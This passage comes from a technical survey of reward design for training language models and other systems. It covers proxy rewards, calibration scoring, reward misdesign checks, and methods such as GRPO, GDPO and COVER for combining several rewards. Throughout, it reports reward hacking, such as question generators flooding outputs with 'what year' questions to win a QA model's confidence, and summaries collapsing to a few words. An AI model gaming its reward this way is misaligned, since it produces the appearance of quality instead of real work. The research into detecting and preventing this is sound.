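Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, got results that at first look much better. They generated questions that required reasoning over several pieces of information, and scored them for fluency, relevance and answerability. They again measured fluency by low perplexity. For relevance, they trained a classifier to distinguish a document's real questions from ones that belonged to another document or had a name swapped. For answerability, they used a question-answering model's confidence in the answer it found.

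Training on any one reward raised the scores on all three, and training on all three together raised each of them by a statistically significant amount. BLEU also rose, from 13.5 to 15.4. A team that looked only at these numbers would conclude that the three qualities help one another. Xie and colleagues also asked people to rate questions about 200 documents:

| Reward used in training | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
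|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

The answerability reward made questions less answerable. Under it, the share of questions asking "what year" rose from 11.2% to 45.0%. The question-answering model was trained on many questions about dates, so it gave high confidence to any question that asked for a year. One high-scoring question asked in what year a book "was born".

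The relevance reward alone improved all three human ratings and cut the share of unreadable questions from 11.8% to 4.4%. It worked better alone than combined with two weaker proxies. It was trained on spoiled questions that resembled mistakes question generators really make, such as naming someone who does not appear in the document. Questions that people rated higher also had higher median relevance rewards, but the median answerability reward was low for both answerable and unanswerable questions.

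Xie and colleagues therefore advise designers to check how well a reward correlates with human judgement before relying on it. BLEU would not have exposed the problem, because it rose under every one of their rewards, including answerability. Part of that rise came from the questions getting shorter. The original model's questions were 1.44 times as long as human-written ones, and training on all three rewards reduced this to 1.13 times.

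### Rewards for answers that a program can check

A program that checks final answers avoids many of these measurement problems, but it can still leave out qualities that matter. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced unreadable, mixed-language reasoning, and that its performance in writing and open-ended question answering was limited because the training covered only reasoning tasks.

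For the successor model, the DeepSeek team added the share of words in the target language to the other rewards. If the target is English, 1,000 words of reasoning with 900 in English would score 0.9, and replacing the other 100 with English would add 0.1. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, keeping those 100 foreign words would still raise the expected total reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. The team accepted a slight loss of performance because people prefer reasoning they can read.

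This score measures language exactly but readability only partially, since a tangled argument written entirely in English would score 1. Before reinforcement learning, the team also trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.

A missing reward for calibration is harder to notice. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else does not measure this, because it gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer and a wrong guess the same score as admitting ignorance.

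Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence $q$, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. Their reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. No other stated confidence gives a higher average. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average if the model states $p$ as its confidence. An answer with a 30% chance would therefore earn only 0.09, so the model still gains by giving its best answer.

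Small changes to this formula would break it. With the Brier penalty alone, the honest 60% answer would average −0.24 and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so training would favour wrong answers. A logarithmic penalty, also standard for grading forecasts, fails even with the point for correctness included, because the honest 60% answer averages −0.07 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, the value of a correct answer. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward favours both the answer most likely to be right and an honest statement of confidence.

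They trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the paragraphs needed to answer them, and tested it on similar questions and six other datasets. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
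|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness harmed calibration on the other tasks, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The error fell on the trained task, but apparently only because the model got more answers right. On both sets of tasks, calibration error matched the share of questions the model got wrong (0.37 and 37% on the trained task, 0.46 and 46% on the others), as it would if the model gave every answer near-total confidence.

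The Brier term lowered accuracy on the trained task by 0.9 percentage points. Outputs were also longer, averaging 249 tokens instead of 92, because Damani and colleagues prompted the model to discuss its uncertainty. When they dropped that discussion, outputs shrank to 113 tokens and the calibration error on other tasks was 0.26, still far below the 0.46 of the model trained only on correctness. Adding the discussion to that model reduced its error only to 0.39, so the reward improved calibration more than the prompt did.

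### One reward at a time in speech synthesis

The same trade-offs appear outside text. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use three rewards for systems that read text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording. A speaker-recognition model scores how closely the voice matches the recording, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio so they can count errors, and a third model predicts how listeners would rate the sound quality.

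Wang and colleagues report that training on a single reward often raised that reward but worsened other essential qualities. They give no figures for those runs, but their comparison with earlier work includes a similar case. A method that trains on a speech recogniser's errors cut the English word error rate of one version of the CosyVoice 3 system from 2.21% to 1.45%, but similarity to the original voice fell from 0.720 to 0.695.

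When Wang and colleagues trained another version of CosyVoice 3 on all three rewards, voice similarity in English rose from 0.701 to 0.743, while the word error rate barely changed (2.42% before, 2.49% after). They measured similarity with a different speaker-recognition model from the one used in the reward, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely exploited quirks of the reward's model. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers also compared 30 samples from before and after training, and both groups preferred the trained system.

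### Ranking outputs before training

All these teams found the faults in their rewards by training on them, but such faults can often be found with pencil and paper. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to rewards for self-driving cars from 19 publications.

The simplest check is to compute the reward for two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the car that crashed the higher total.

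Suppose a reward gives a car 1 point per kilometre and deducts 5 for a collision. On a 20-kilometre trip, a crash halfway earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the deduction to 100 gives the crash −90 points, which is worse than staying parked, so the reward passes the check.

It could still permit far too much risk. Knox and colleagues therefore also look for the indifference point, the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same average reward:

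$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward of each outcome. In the made-up case, a successful trip earns 20 points, so $0=20p-90(1-p)$ and $p$ is about 0.82. A car that crashes on 18% of its trips, or about once every 100 kilometres, scores the same as one that never sets off.

Both of the published rewards that passed the first check failed this one. None of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would favour driving over parking even with about 2,000 times that teenager's crash rate. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

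Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy penalty for crashes can teach an unskilled policy never to move. They suggest starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

The indifference check is also easy to apply to text. Suppose a reward for summaries gives 1 point for each true claim and deducts $k$ points for each false one. A claim with probability $p$ of being true is worth adding if $p$ is greater than $k/(1+k)$. With $k=1$, any claim more likely true than false is worth adding. An editor who wants at least 95% certainty has to set $k$ at 19. A reward for correctness alone has $k=0$, so it encourages guessing because any claim with some chance of being true is worth adding.

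Some other checks concern what goes into the formula. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded conduct that the designers thought would lead to good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. But a good driver sometimes changes lanes to keep clear of a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes instead, or to keep such hints separate from the true reward and use a method known not to change which policy is best. They also warn against counting one outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, as adding ROUGE-1 to ROUGE-2 in a summary reward would count many of the same words twice.

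Knox and colleagues suggest looking for loopholes by scoring an output with a suspected fault, and again with only that fault removed. If the faulty version scores higher, the formula probably has a loophole. The library summary with the stray "not" comes close to failing this test, since deleting the word does not raise its ROUGE recall. Designers can also change a detail that should not affect the score. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, two questions had the same fault, a person's name repeated after the question mark. The one about Dan Smith got a high fluency reward and the one about Kenji Mizoguchi a low one, because the language model penalised rare names. Swapping names in a few questions before training would have revealed this. Designers can test a rubric by editing answers in much the same way.

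Hand-made pairs cover only faults that someone has thought of, so designers also need ratings of a wider sample. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for this purpose that compares a person's preferences among behaviours with those the reward implies. The result may mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

The sample that people rate should include the kinds of text that training tends to produce, such as loops, fragments and sentences copied from the source, because honest ratings of ordinary outputs are not enough. Hosking and Riedel's proxies correlated moderately with human ratings, but training on them still made the questions worse. Reading the outputs with the highest rewards also helps, since training will make more like them.

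### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers instead write a reward, train on it and adjust it until the behaviour seems right. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. All eight teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

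A designer risks overfitting a reward to the algorithm and settings used during tuning. The reward may then do worse than another one when these change. Booth and colleagues studied this in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

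They tested 5,196 such rewards by training agents on them and counting the steps the agents spent without hunger. Some rewards that worked well with one learning rate, algorithm or discount factor (the weight given to later rewards) worked badly with another. Rankings of the rewards under different settings were largely uncorrelated.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could, choosing the algorithm, the settings and the reward's four numbers. Of the experts, 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm and settings they had chosen, and 53% wrote rewards that failed to express the task, because the policy with the highest reward was very different from what the expert wanted. Real tasks should be harder than this one, which was a simple grid with only four numbers to choose.

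Many of the experts went wrong by judging each situation by itself, whereas training adds up rewards over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for being fed, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. This order is sensible, but an agent at the food can eat for only about ten steps before it gets thirsty, so it gains about 1 point over staying at the water. It then loses 0.9 points on each step of the walk back to the water, which takes at least three steps, for a total loss of at least 2.7 points. The agent therefore scores higher by staying at the water, hungry, for nearly the whole run.

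Knox and colleagues add that designers probably train for longer with the final reward than they did while tuning it. The designers would then miss any damage that appears only late in training, like the fall in utility in the content-recommendation example.

They see two legitimate uses for trial and error. Designers may tune temporary hints that help the policy learn, if they keep these hints separate from the true reward. They may also change the reward when watching the policy has changed their minds about what they want, just as people in the study by Shankar and colleagues revised their criteria while grading outputs.

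## Combining several scores into one reward

Once every quality has a score, the designer has to turn the scores into the one number that training raises. Most designers use a weighted sum:

$$s(y)=\lambda_1r_1(y)+\lambda_2r_2(y)+\dots+\lambda_nr_n(y)$$

Here $r_j(y)$ is the score of output $y$ on quality $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight on that quality. The weights determine how much gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.7 on completeness and 0.3 on accuracy, a gain of 0.3 in completeness makes up for a loss of 0.7 in accuracy. This trade-off stays the same however bad the summary already is, so a high score on one quality can make up for total failure on another.

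### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a policy can write three summaries of an article, each scored for completeness and readability. The first is complete but unreadable and scores (1, 0). The second is readable but contains none of the article's content, and scores (0, 1). The third is moderately complete and readable, and scores (0.45, 0.45).

Suppose one summary scores 1 for completeness and 0 for readability, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. With weight $w$ on completeness and $1-w$ on readability, their combined scores are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so one of the first two summaries always scores highest, although both are useless. On a graph, the balanced summary lies just below the straight line between the other two, and no choice of weights can give a point there the highest combined score. If it had scored 0.55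 on both qualities, it would have scored highest for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

Multiplying the scores solves this case, because the product is 0 for each extreme and about 0.20 for the balanced summary. Taking the lower of the two scores also works.

Averages can hide the problem. A policy that writes each extreme half the time averages 0.5 on both qualities, which looks better than the balanced summary's 0.45, yet every summary it writes is useless. Evaluators can detect this by counting the summaries that score at least, say, 0.4 on both qualities. For the same reason, a designer who uses a product must multiply each summary's scores before averaging across summaries. The mixed policy's average product is 0, but the product of its averages is 0.25, which is higher than the balanced summary's product.

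Multiplying scores also causes problems. If every summary in a group scores 0 for readability, all the products are 0 and the model can't learn from differences in completeness. A product can also rank summaries differently than an editor would. In the earlier example of two summaries scored on four qualities, the half-false Summary B beats the accurate Summary A on the product, 0.36 to 0.32, as well as on the plain average. Doubling the weight on accuracy puts A ahead, as does giving no credit to any summary with accuracy below 0.9. Some rubrics apply a similar rule to groups of criteria that must all be met.

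### Scale as a hidden weight

Because GRPO compares outputs within a group, a score's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread in that group. If a summary's accuracy is scored from 0 to 1 and its length score is minus the number of words, then with equal weights, one extra word lowers the reward as much as a drop in accuracy from 1 to 0.

Scores on the same scale from 0 to 1 can still have unequal influence on the update. If accuracy in a group ranges from 0.2 to 1 and readability only from 0.78 to 0.82, accuracy determines nearly the whole update. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes this as a bias towards rewards with high variance and corrects it by reweighting each reward according to its variance. In tests on translation and instruction following, the corrected method avoided reward hacking and improved task metrics.

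Designers can also choose a scale deliberately. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) concerns language models that answer questions by searching for documents. Its reward adds the answer's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, to 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a fully right answer always outranks a fully wrong one. The progress score can still reverse the order of two partly right answers. An answer with an F1 of 0.6 and no progress scores 0.60, while one with an F1 of 0.4 and full progress scores 0.65. To choose the weight, the researchers applied several candidates to 3,840 saved outputs and checked how often such reversals would occur.

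GRPO can cancel the weight given to one score in a combined reward. If all the answers in a group are equally wrong, their rewards differ only in the retrieval bonus, which has a weight of 0.25. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which contains the same factor of 0.25, so the bonus has the same effect as it would with a weight of 1.

### Normalising each score separately

Dividing by the spread of the total also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with groups of two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first output fails both tests and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first output fails both and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups (using the sample standard deviation), so the output that passes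 two tests gets the same advantage as the one that passes only one.

GDPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. In a group of two outputs where the first fails both tests, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 if the second passes one test, because the other reward is tied and contributes nothing. If the second passes both, each reward contributes 0.71 and the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable and keeps the two cases distinct.

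GDPO does not preserve every distinction between outputs. Liu and colleagues state that it would give non-zero advantages to three outputs that each pass exactly one of two tests. This is true for each reward separately, but when the rewards are weighted equally, the two sets of advantages cancel exactly.

Separate normalisation can also magnify noise. Suppose a group contains only a true summary with readability 0.80 and a false one with readability 0.81. GRPO on the summed scores strongly favours the true summary. GDPO gives it +0.71 for accuracy and −0.71 for readability, a total of zero, so a 0.01 difference in readability cancels the difference in accuracy. Larger groups soften this effect, but a score with tiny differences still has as much influence as one with large differences. The method is therefore suitable only if small differences in each score reflect real differences in quality.

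Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must call the right outside programs in a fixed format. Over five training runs of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also keeps totals of 1 and 2 distinct, but the model trained that way scored 0% on format.

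They then trained three models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO on all five benchmarks for all three models. Its answers were more accurate in ten of these 15 comparisons, GRPO's in four, and one was a tie, so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is too strong. On AIME, all three models were less accurate after training with either method than before.

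An outside test was less favourable to GDPO. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same two kinds of reward. GDPO's answers were shorter than GRPO's (1,392 tokens against 1,568 on average) but less accurate (59.3% against 60.7%). With rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness instead, GDPO did slightly better than GRPO on both.

Their own method, ORPG, combines the scores even later. It computes a separate gradient for each reward, which is the direction to change the model's parameters to raise that reward. If the two gradients are compatible, ORPG reduces the imbalance between their sizes and adds them. If they conflict, it can remove the part of the length gradient that opposes correctness. ORPG reached 66.7% accuracy in mathematics, with longer answers averaging 2,554 tokens. Part of the gain may come from comparing lengths only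 among correct answers, which ORPG also does.

### Points that depend on another quality

In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Models trained with GRPO and GDPO both reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, but at 0.25 clearly more AIME answers exceeded the length limit.

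Liu and colleagues gave the point for length only to answers that were also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. This worked better than changing how the two rewards were weighted. The table gives the AIME results for a DeepSeek-R1 model with seven billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
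| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version made the model both more accurate and more concise than before training. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect under the conditional rule.

For programming problems, Liu and colleagues combined the conditional length reward with a reward for passing tests, then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, adding this third reward reduced the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5% on a set of contest problems. The test pass rate barely changed (65.8% before, 65.6% after), though slightly more answers exceeded the length limit.

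### Which qualities rise at the next step

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a formula for what one training step does to each quality. They treat a step as a choice of new policy that raises the average combined score $s$ but pays a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy $p$. The best new policy is

$$p^+(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{\eta s(y')}}$$

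where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The formula follows in four moves:

1. For a small step, $e^{\eta s(y)}$ is approximately $1+\eta s(y)$.
2. The denominator is then approximately $1+\eta\bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the current average score.
3. So $p^+(y)$ is approximately $p(y)\,[1+\eta(s(y)-\bar s)]$. Outputs with above-average scores become more likely, in proportion to how far above average they are.
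4. Multiplying by $r_m(y)$, the score on quality $m$, and adding over all outputs gives the new average of that quality. The change is $\eta$ times the average of $r_m(y)(s(y)-\bar s)$, which is the covariance of the quality and the combined score.

$$\Delta\bar r_m\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)$$

A quality rises at the next step if, among the outputs the policy writes now, it tends to be high when the combined score is high. With many prompts, the relevant figure is the average covariance across them. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

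$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\lambda_m\mathrm{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{j\neq m}\lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$$

The first part is the effect of the quality's own weight. It is zero if all outputs are equally good on that quality, whatever the weight. An omitted quality has $\lambda_m=0$, so it depends entirely on the second part, its covariance with the qualities the reward measures.

For a worked case, suppose the policy writes two summaries of an article, each with probability 0.5. One is accurate but incomplete, scoring 1 for accuracy and 0 for completeness, and the other is the reverse. With weights of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on completeness, the accurate summary has a combined score of 0.3 and the other has 0.7. The gap in accuracy is 1 and the gap in combined score is −0.4. For two outputs, the covariance is the product of both probabilities and both gaps:

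$$0.5\times0.5\times1\times(-0.4)=-0.1$$

With $\eta=0.1$, average accuracy falls from 0.50 to about 0.49, even though accuracy has a positive weight in the reward. If the reward consisted only of completeness, the covariance would be −0.25 and accuracy would fall two and a half times as fast.

After 100 such steps with the original weights, the policy writes the inaccurate summary about 98% of the time. By then the covariance has shrunk to about −0.007, because there is hardly any accuracy left to lose. A covariance near zero can mean that a quality is safe or that it has already collapsed, so developers also need to track the quality itself.

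GRPO's real updates differ from this idealised step partly because of clipping, which removes the part of an update that would change a token's probability too much. Lu and Jiang prove that a quality that would rise without clipping still rises if clipping removes little enough of the update.

### Nine ways to combine, one recurring loss

Lu and Jiang also compared nine existing algorithms for training on several objectives. Five combine rewards, including the plain weighted sum, and four combine gradients. In their main experiment, models answered mathematics problems with three pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a marked answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as two list items or words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required a response shorter than the average of all responses so far, so the target got harder as responses shrank.

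The table gives results for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on each reward alone and on their equally weighted sum.

| Reward | Accuracy | Clarity | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

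With all three rewards, accuracy rose to about 0.50 early in training and then fell while the other two scores improved. Accuracy also fell after its peak when it was the only reward, but less than half as much, so most of the fall came from combining the objectives. Of the nine algorithms, only PAMA avoided a substantial fall on this model, because it failed to learn the task.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Under the same procedure, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost accuracy only with the plain weighted sum. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

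Lu and Jiang suggest that training gets stuck more easily when a model gives the best response little probability, or when the updates from different tokens cancel out. They can't test this directly because the necessary quantities require too much computation for models of this size. Gradients that point in opposite directions for different objectives are a common warning sign, but they were rare even in runs where accuracy fell.

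Algorithms that can reach compromises no weighted sum would select can still fail badly in other ways. Tchebycheff scalarisation is one such algorithm in principle, because it concentrates on whichever objective is furthest from its target. On the small Qwen2.5 model, it kept accuracy higher than the weighted sum did, but its responses were three to four times as long as those of Lu and Jiang's own method. In a test of instruction following, it collapsed to one-token responses.

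The worst loss from a weighted sum came in news summarisation, where the three rewards were conciseness, ROUGE-L recall (coverage of the reference summary) and ROUGE-L precision (the share of the summary that matches the reference). Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Precision rose from 0.155 to 0.794, since a few safe words can match the reference well, but recall fell from 0.241 to 0.054, even though it had a third of the total weight throughout.

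The covariance law predicted some of these losses and missed others. In the instruction-following test, a reward for longer answers had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, and its score fell by 0.04. But coverage in the summarisation run and accuracy in the mathematics run also fell, even though the covariance was negative on only about 2% of prompts for coverage and almost none for accuracy. Lu and Jiang attribute the misses to the fact that the law describes one small step, not the combined effect of hundreds.

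### Adjusting the weights during training

Lu and Jiang used the law to design a controller called COVER. For each quality, it keeps a running average of the covariance between the quality's score and the advantages that drive the update. If the average falls below a target, COVER raises that quality's weight, and does so faster when the shortfall is larger. COVER never lowers a weight, although a quality's share of the total can shrink when other weights rise. COVER uses outputs that training has already scored, so it adds almost no computation.

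On the small Qwen2.5 model, the highest covariance target tested raised final accuracy from 0.358 with the plain weighted sum to 0.435. The conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and accuracy's share of the total weight grew from 33% to 74%. Targets of 0.15 or less had little effect. The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step, as a schedule of growing weights would, without having to detect a problem.

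For programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 0.090 with COVER, compared with 0.141 without it, but conciseness again suffered. COVER did not prevent the collapse of the news summaries. Their coverage score fell by almost half in the first ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. On the Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, the target that had worked best on the small model did worse than no controller over the first 210 steps. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER helps only with gradual declines and that it protects one quality by sacrificing another.

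### Equal weights in practice

Many recent systems simply normalise the scores and average them. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to write texts of several thousand words, using three rewards:

- The length reward is 1 if the text falls within a range that another language model considers suitable, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay, and declines steadily outside it.
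- The writing reward comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons, meant to capture fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- The format reward checks the output's structure and penalises repetition, because otherwise the policy could reach the right length by writing nearly the same paragraph again and again.

Wu and colleagues feared that a reward with a larger numerical scale would dominate a plain average, so they normalised each reward within its group, much as GDPO does, and gave the three results equal weight. On 100 writing tasks graded by a language model, an early version's chess-style rating rose from 200 to over 600 during training. The final model, which also had extra pretraining and planned its text before writing, scored 1,447, compared with 1,343 for DeepSeek-R1. The main experiments don't compare this method with plain averaging, so they don't show how much the normalisation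 helped. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the writing reward does not cover detailed factual accuracy, and averaging cannot make up for this because none of the three rewards measures it.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding an image-captioning model for one quality can make its captions worse in other ways. Training an earlier model to write captions that help answer questions about a picture raised its score on a question-answering benchmark from 70.0 to 82.6, but made its captions three times as long and lowered its score in head-to-head comparisons of captions from −34.0 to −50.6. Ye and colleagues started from the same base model and rewarded correct statements, coverage of a reference caption and good language, normalising each reward separately and counting the language score only if the caption's length was reasonable. The question-answering score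 rose less, to 75.0, but the head-to-head score rose to −3.8.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* appears to make the strongest case for equal weights, concluding that they consistently outperform targeted ones. Its rewards combine three scores for business process diagrams: correct syntax, ease of understanding, and match with a reference diagram. The table gives results for its Llama model, trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, under five rewards that differ only in weights or implementation. The scores cover only valid diagrams.

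| Weights | Syntax | Ease | Match | Valid diagrams (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Equal, separate implementation | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on ease | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on match | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Each quality scored lower when it had most of the weight than when the weights were equal. The researchers suggest that the four outputs in a group may differ too little on the emphasised quality, so the training signal is mostly noise.

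But the first two rows come from mathematically identical rewards, and their syntax scores differ by 0.057. When the researchers skipped the supervised training, the same two rewards gave syntax scores of 0.664 and 0.839, while a reward with 60% of its weight on match gave 0.867. Two runs of one reward can differ almost as much as runs with different weights. The experiments show that giving a quality more weight does not reliably improve it, but they don't establish that equal weights are best.

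Adjusting the weights can change the scores on some rewards. In Lu and Jiang's instruction-following test, raising the weight on the reward for longer answers from 0.33 to 0.55 raised that reward's score from 0.715 to 0.993, while the score for following the instructions fell from 0.693 to 0.612.

A combined reward must also assign a score to invalid outputs. The process-model rewards in the table give an invalid diagram −1. When the researchers changed this to 0, the Qwen model drew nearly the same simple diagram for every description. Its three scores averaged about 0.75, compared with 0.79 with the penalty, so repeating this diagram was not the best way to earn the reward.

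### Can one number be enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a single number can represent several goals. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, in *Reward is Enough*, propose that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply, establishes that they mean a scalar reward, a single number. It quotes their view that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and his colleagues also prefer one general method to special methods for several objectives, because a solution to the general problem would cover the special cases.

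Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who worked on the reply, set out their objections in an Alignment Forum post. They recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They answer that no set of weights can produce some compromises, as with the three summaries above. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is hard, because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. In their work on avoiding harmful side effects, tuning an agent to behave safely sometimes took much longer with a single reward than with separate ones.

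A non-linear formula can reach compromises that a weighted sum misses, but it can also delay the reward. Suppose an agent should maximise one objective provided that another ends above a threshold. The second objective may cross the threshold and later fall back, so the designer can compute the reward only at the end of the task, and the agent gets no guidance before then. This matters less for text, since language models usually get their reward only at the end anyway.

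Vamplew and colleagues prefer to give the agent the scores separately, along with a function that describes how the user values them. The agent learns how its actions affect each objective and combines the results using that function. If the user's preferences change, the agent can still use what it has learned about each objective, whereas an agent trained on one number must learn a new policy. Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach needs more computation and that its algorithms are less mature.

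Silver and colleagues are right that a single reward number can express how good an individual output is. If an editor can rank the possible summaries of an article consistently, a designer can in principle give better summaries higher numbers. Weighted sums fail on the three-summary example, but multiplying the scores works and also produces a single number.

Preferences about a whole collection of outputs are harder to express. An editor who wants variety may prefer a policy that mixes different kinds of summary. The average reward of such a mixture cannot exceed that of its best single summary, so a reward that scores each summary by itself cannot favour variety for its own sake.

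GDPO and ORPG often did better in experiments by keeping the scores separate for longer, which gives some support to what Vamplew and colleagues say about learning. But GDPO still ends with one advantage per output, and ORPG with one update to the model, so neither offers the flexibility that Vamplew and colleagues want. If the editor decides that brevity matters less, the developer has to change the reward and retrain the model.

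## Learning a reward from examples of good work

An editor who can't write a formula for readability can still provide examples of readable summaries. Good examples have many qualities at once, including some that nobody thought to list, so a reward learned from them might spare designers much of the work of listing, measuring and weighting those qualities. Examples can also be easier to get than judgements. A newspaper's archive, for instance, may already hold thousands of edited summaries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, gives the cost and noise of human comparisons as a reason to consider examples instead.

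A model usually learns from examples through supervised learning, which never scores the model's own texts. One early mistake can therefore lead the model into text unlike any example, where it makes more mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning instead finds a reward that scores the examples highly, then uses that reward to train the model on its own texts.

### Training two models against each other

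Adversarial reward learning does this with a second model, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an output came from the examples and not from the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. The discriminator trains on these outputs and on human ones, learning to give the human ones higher scores.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as its reward.
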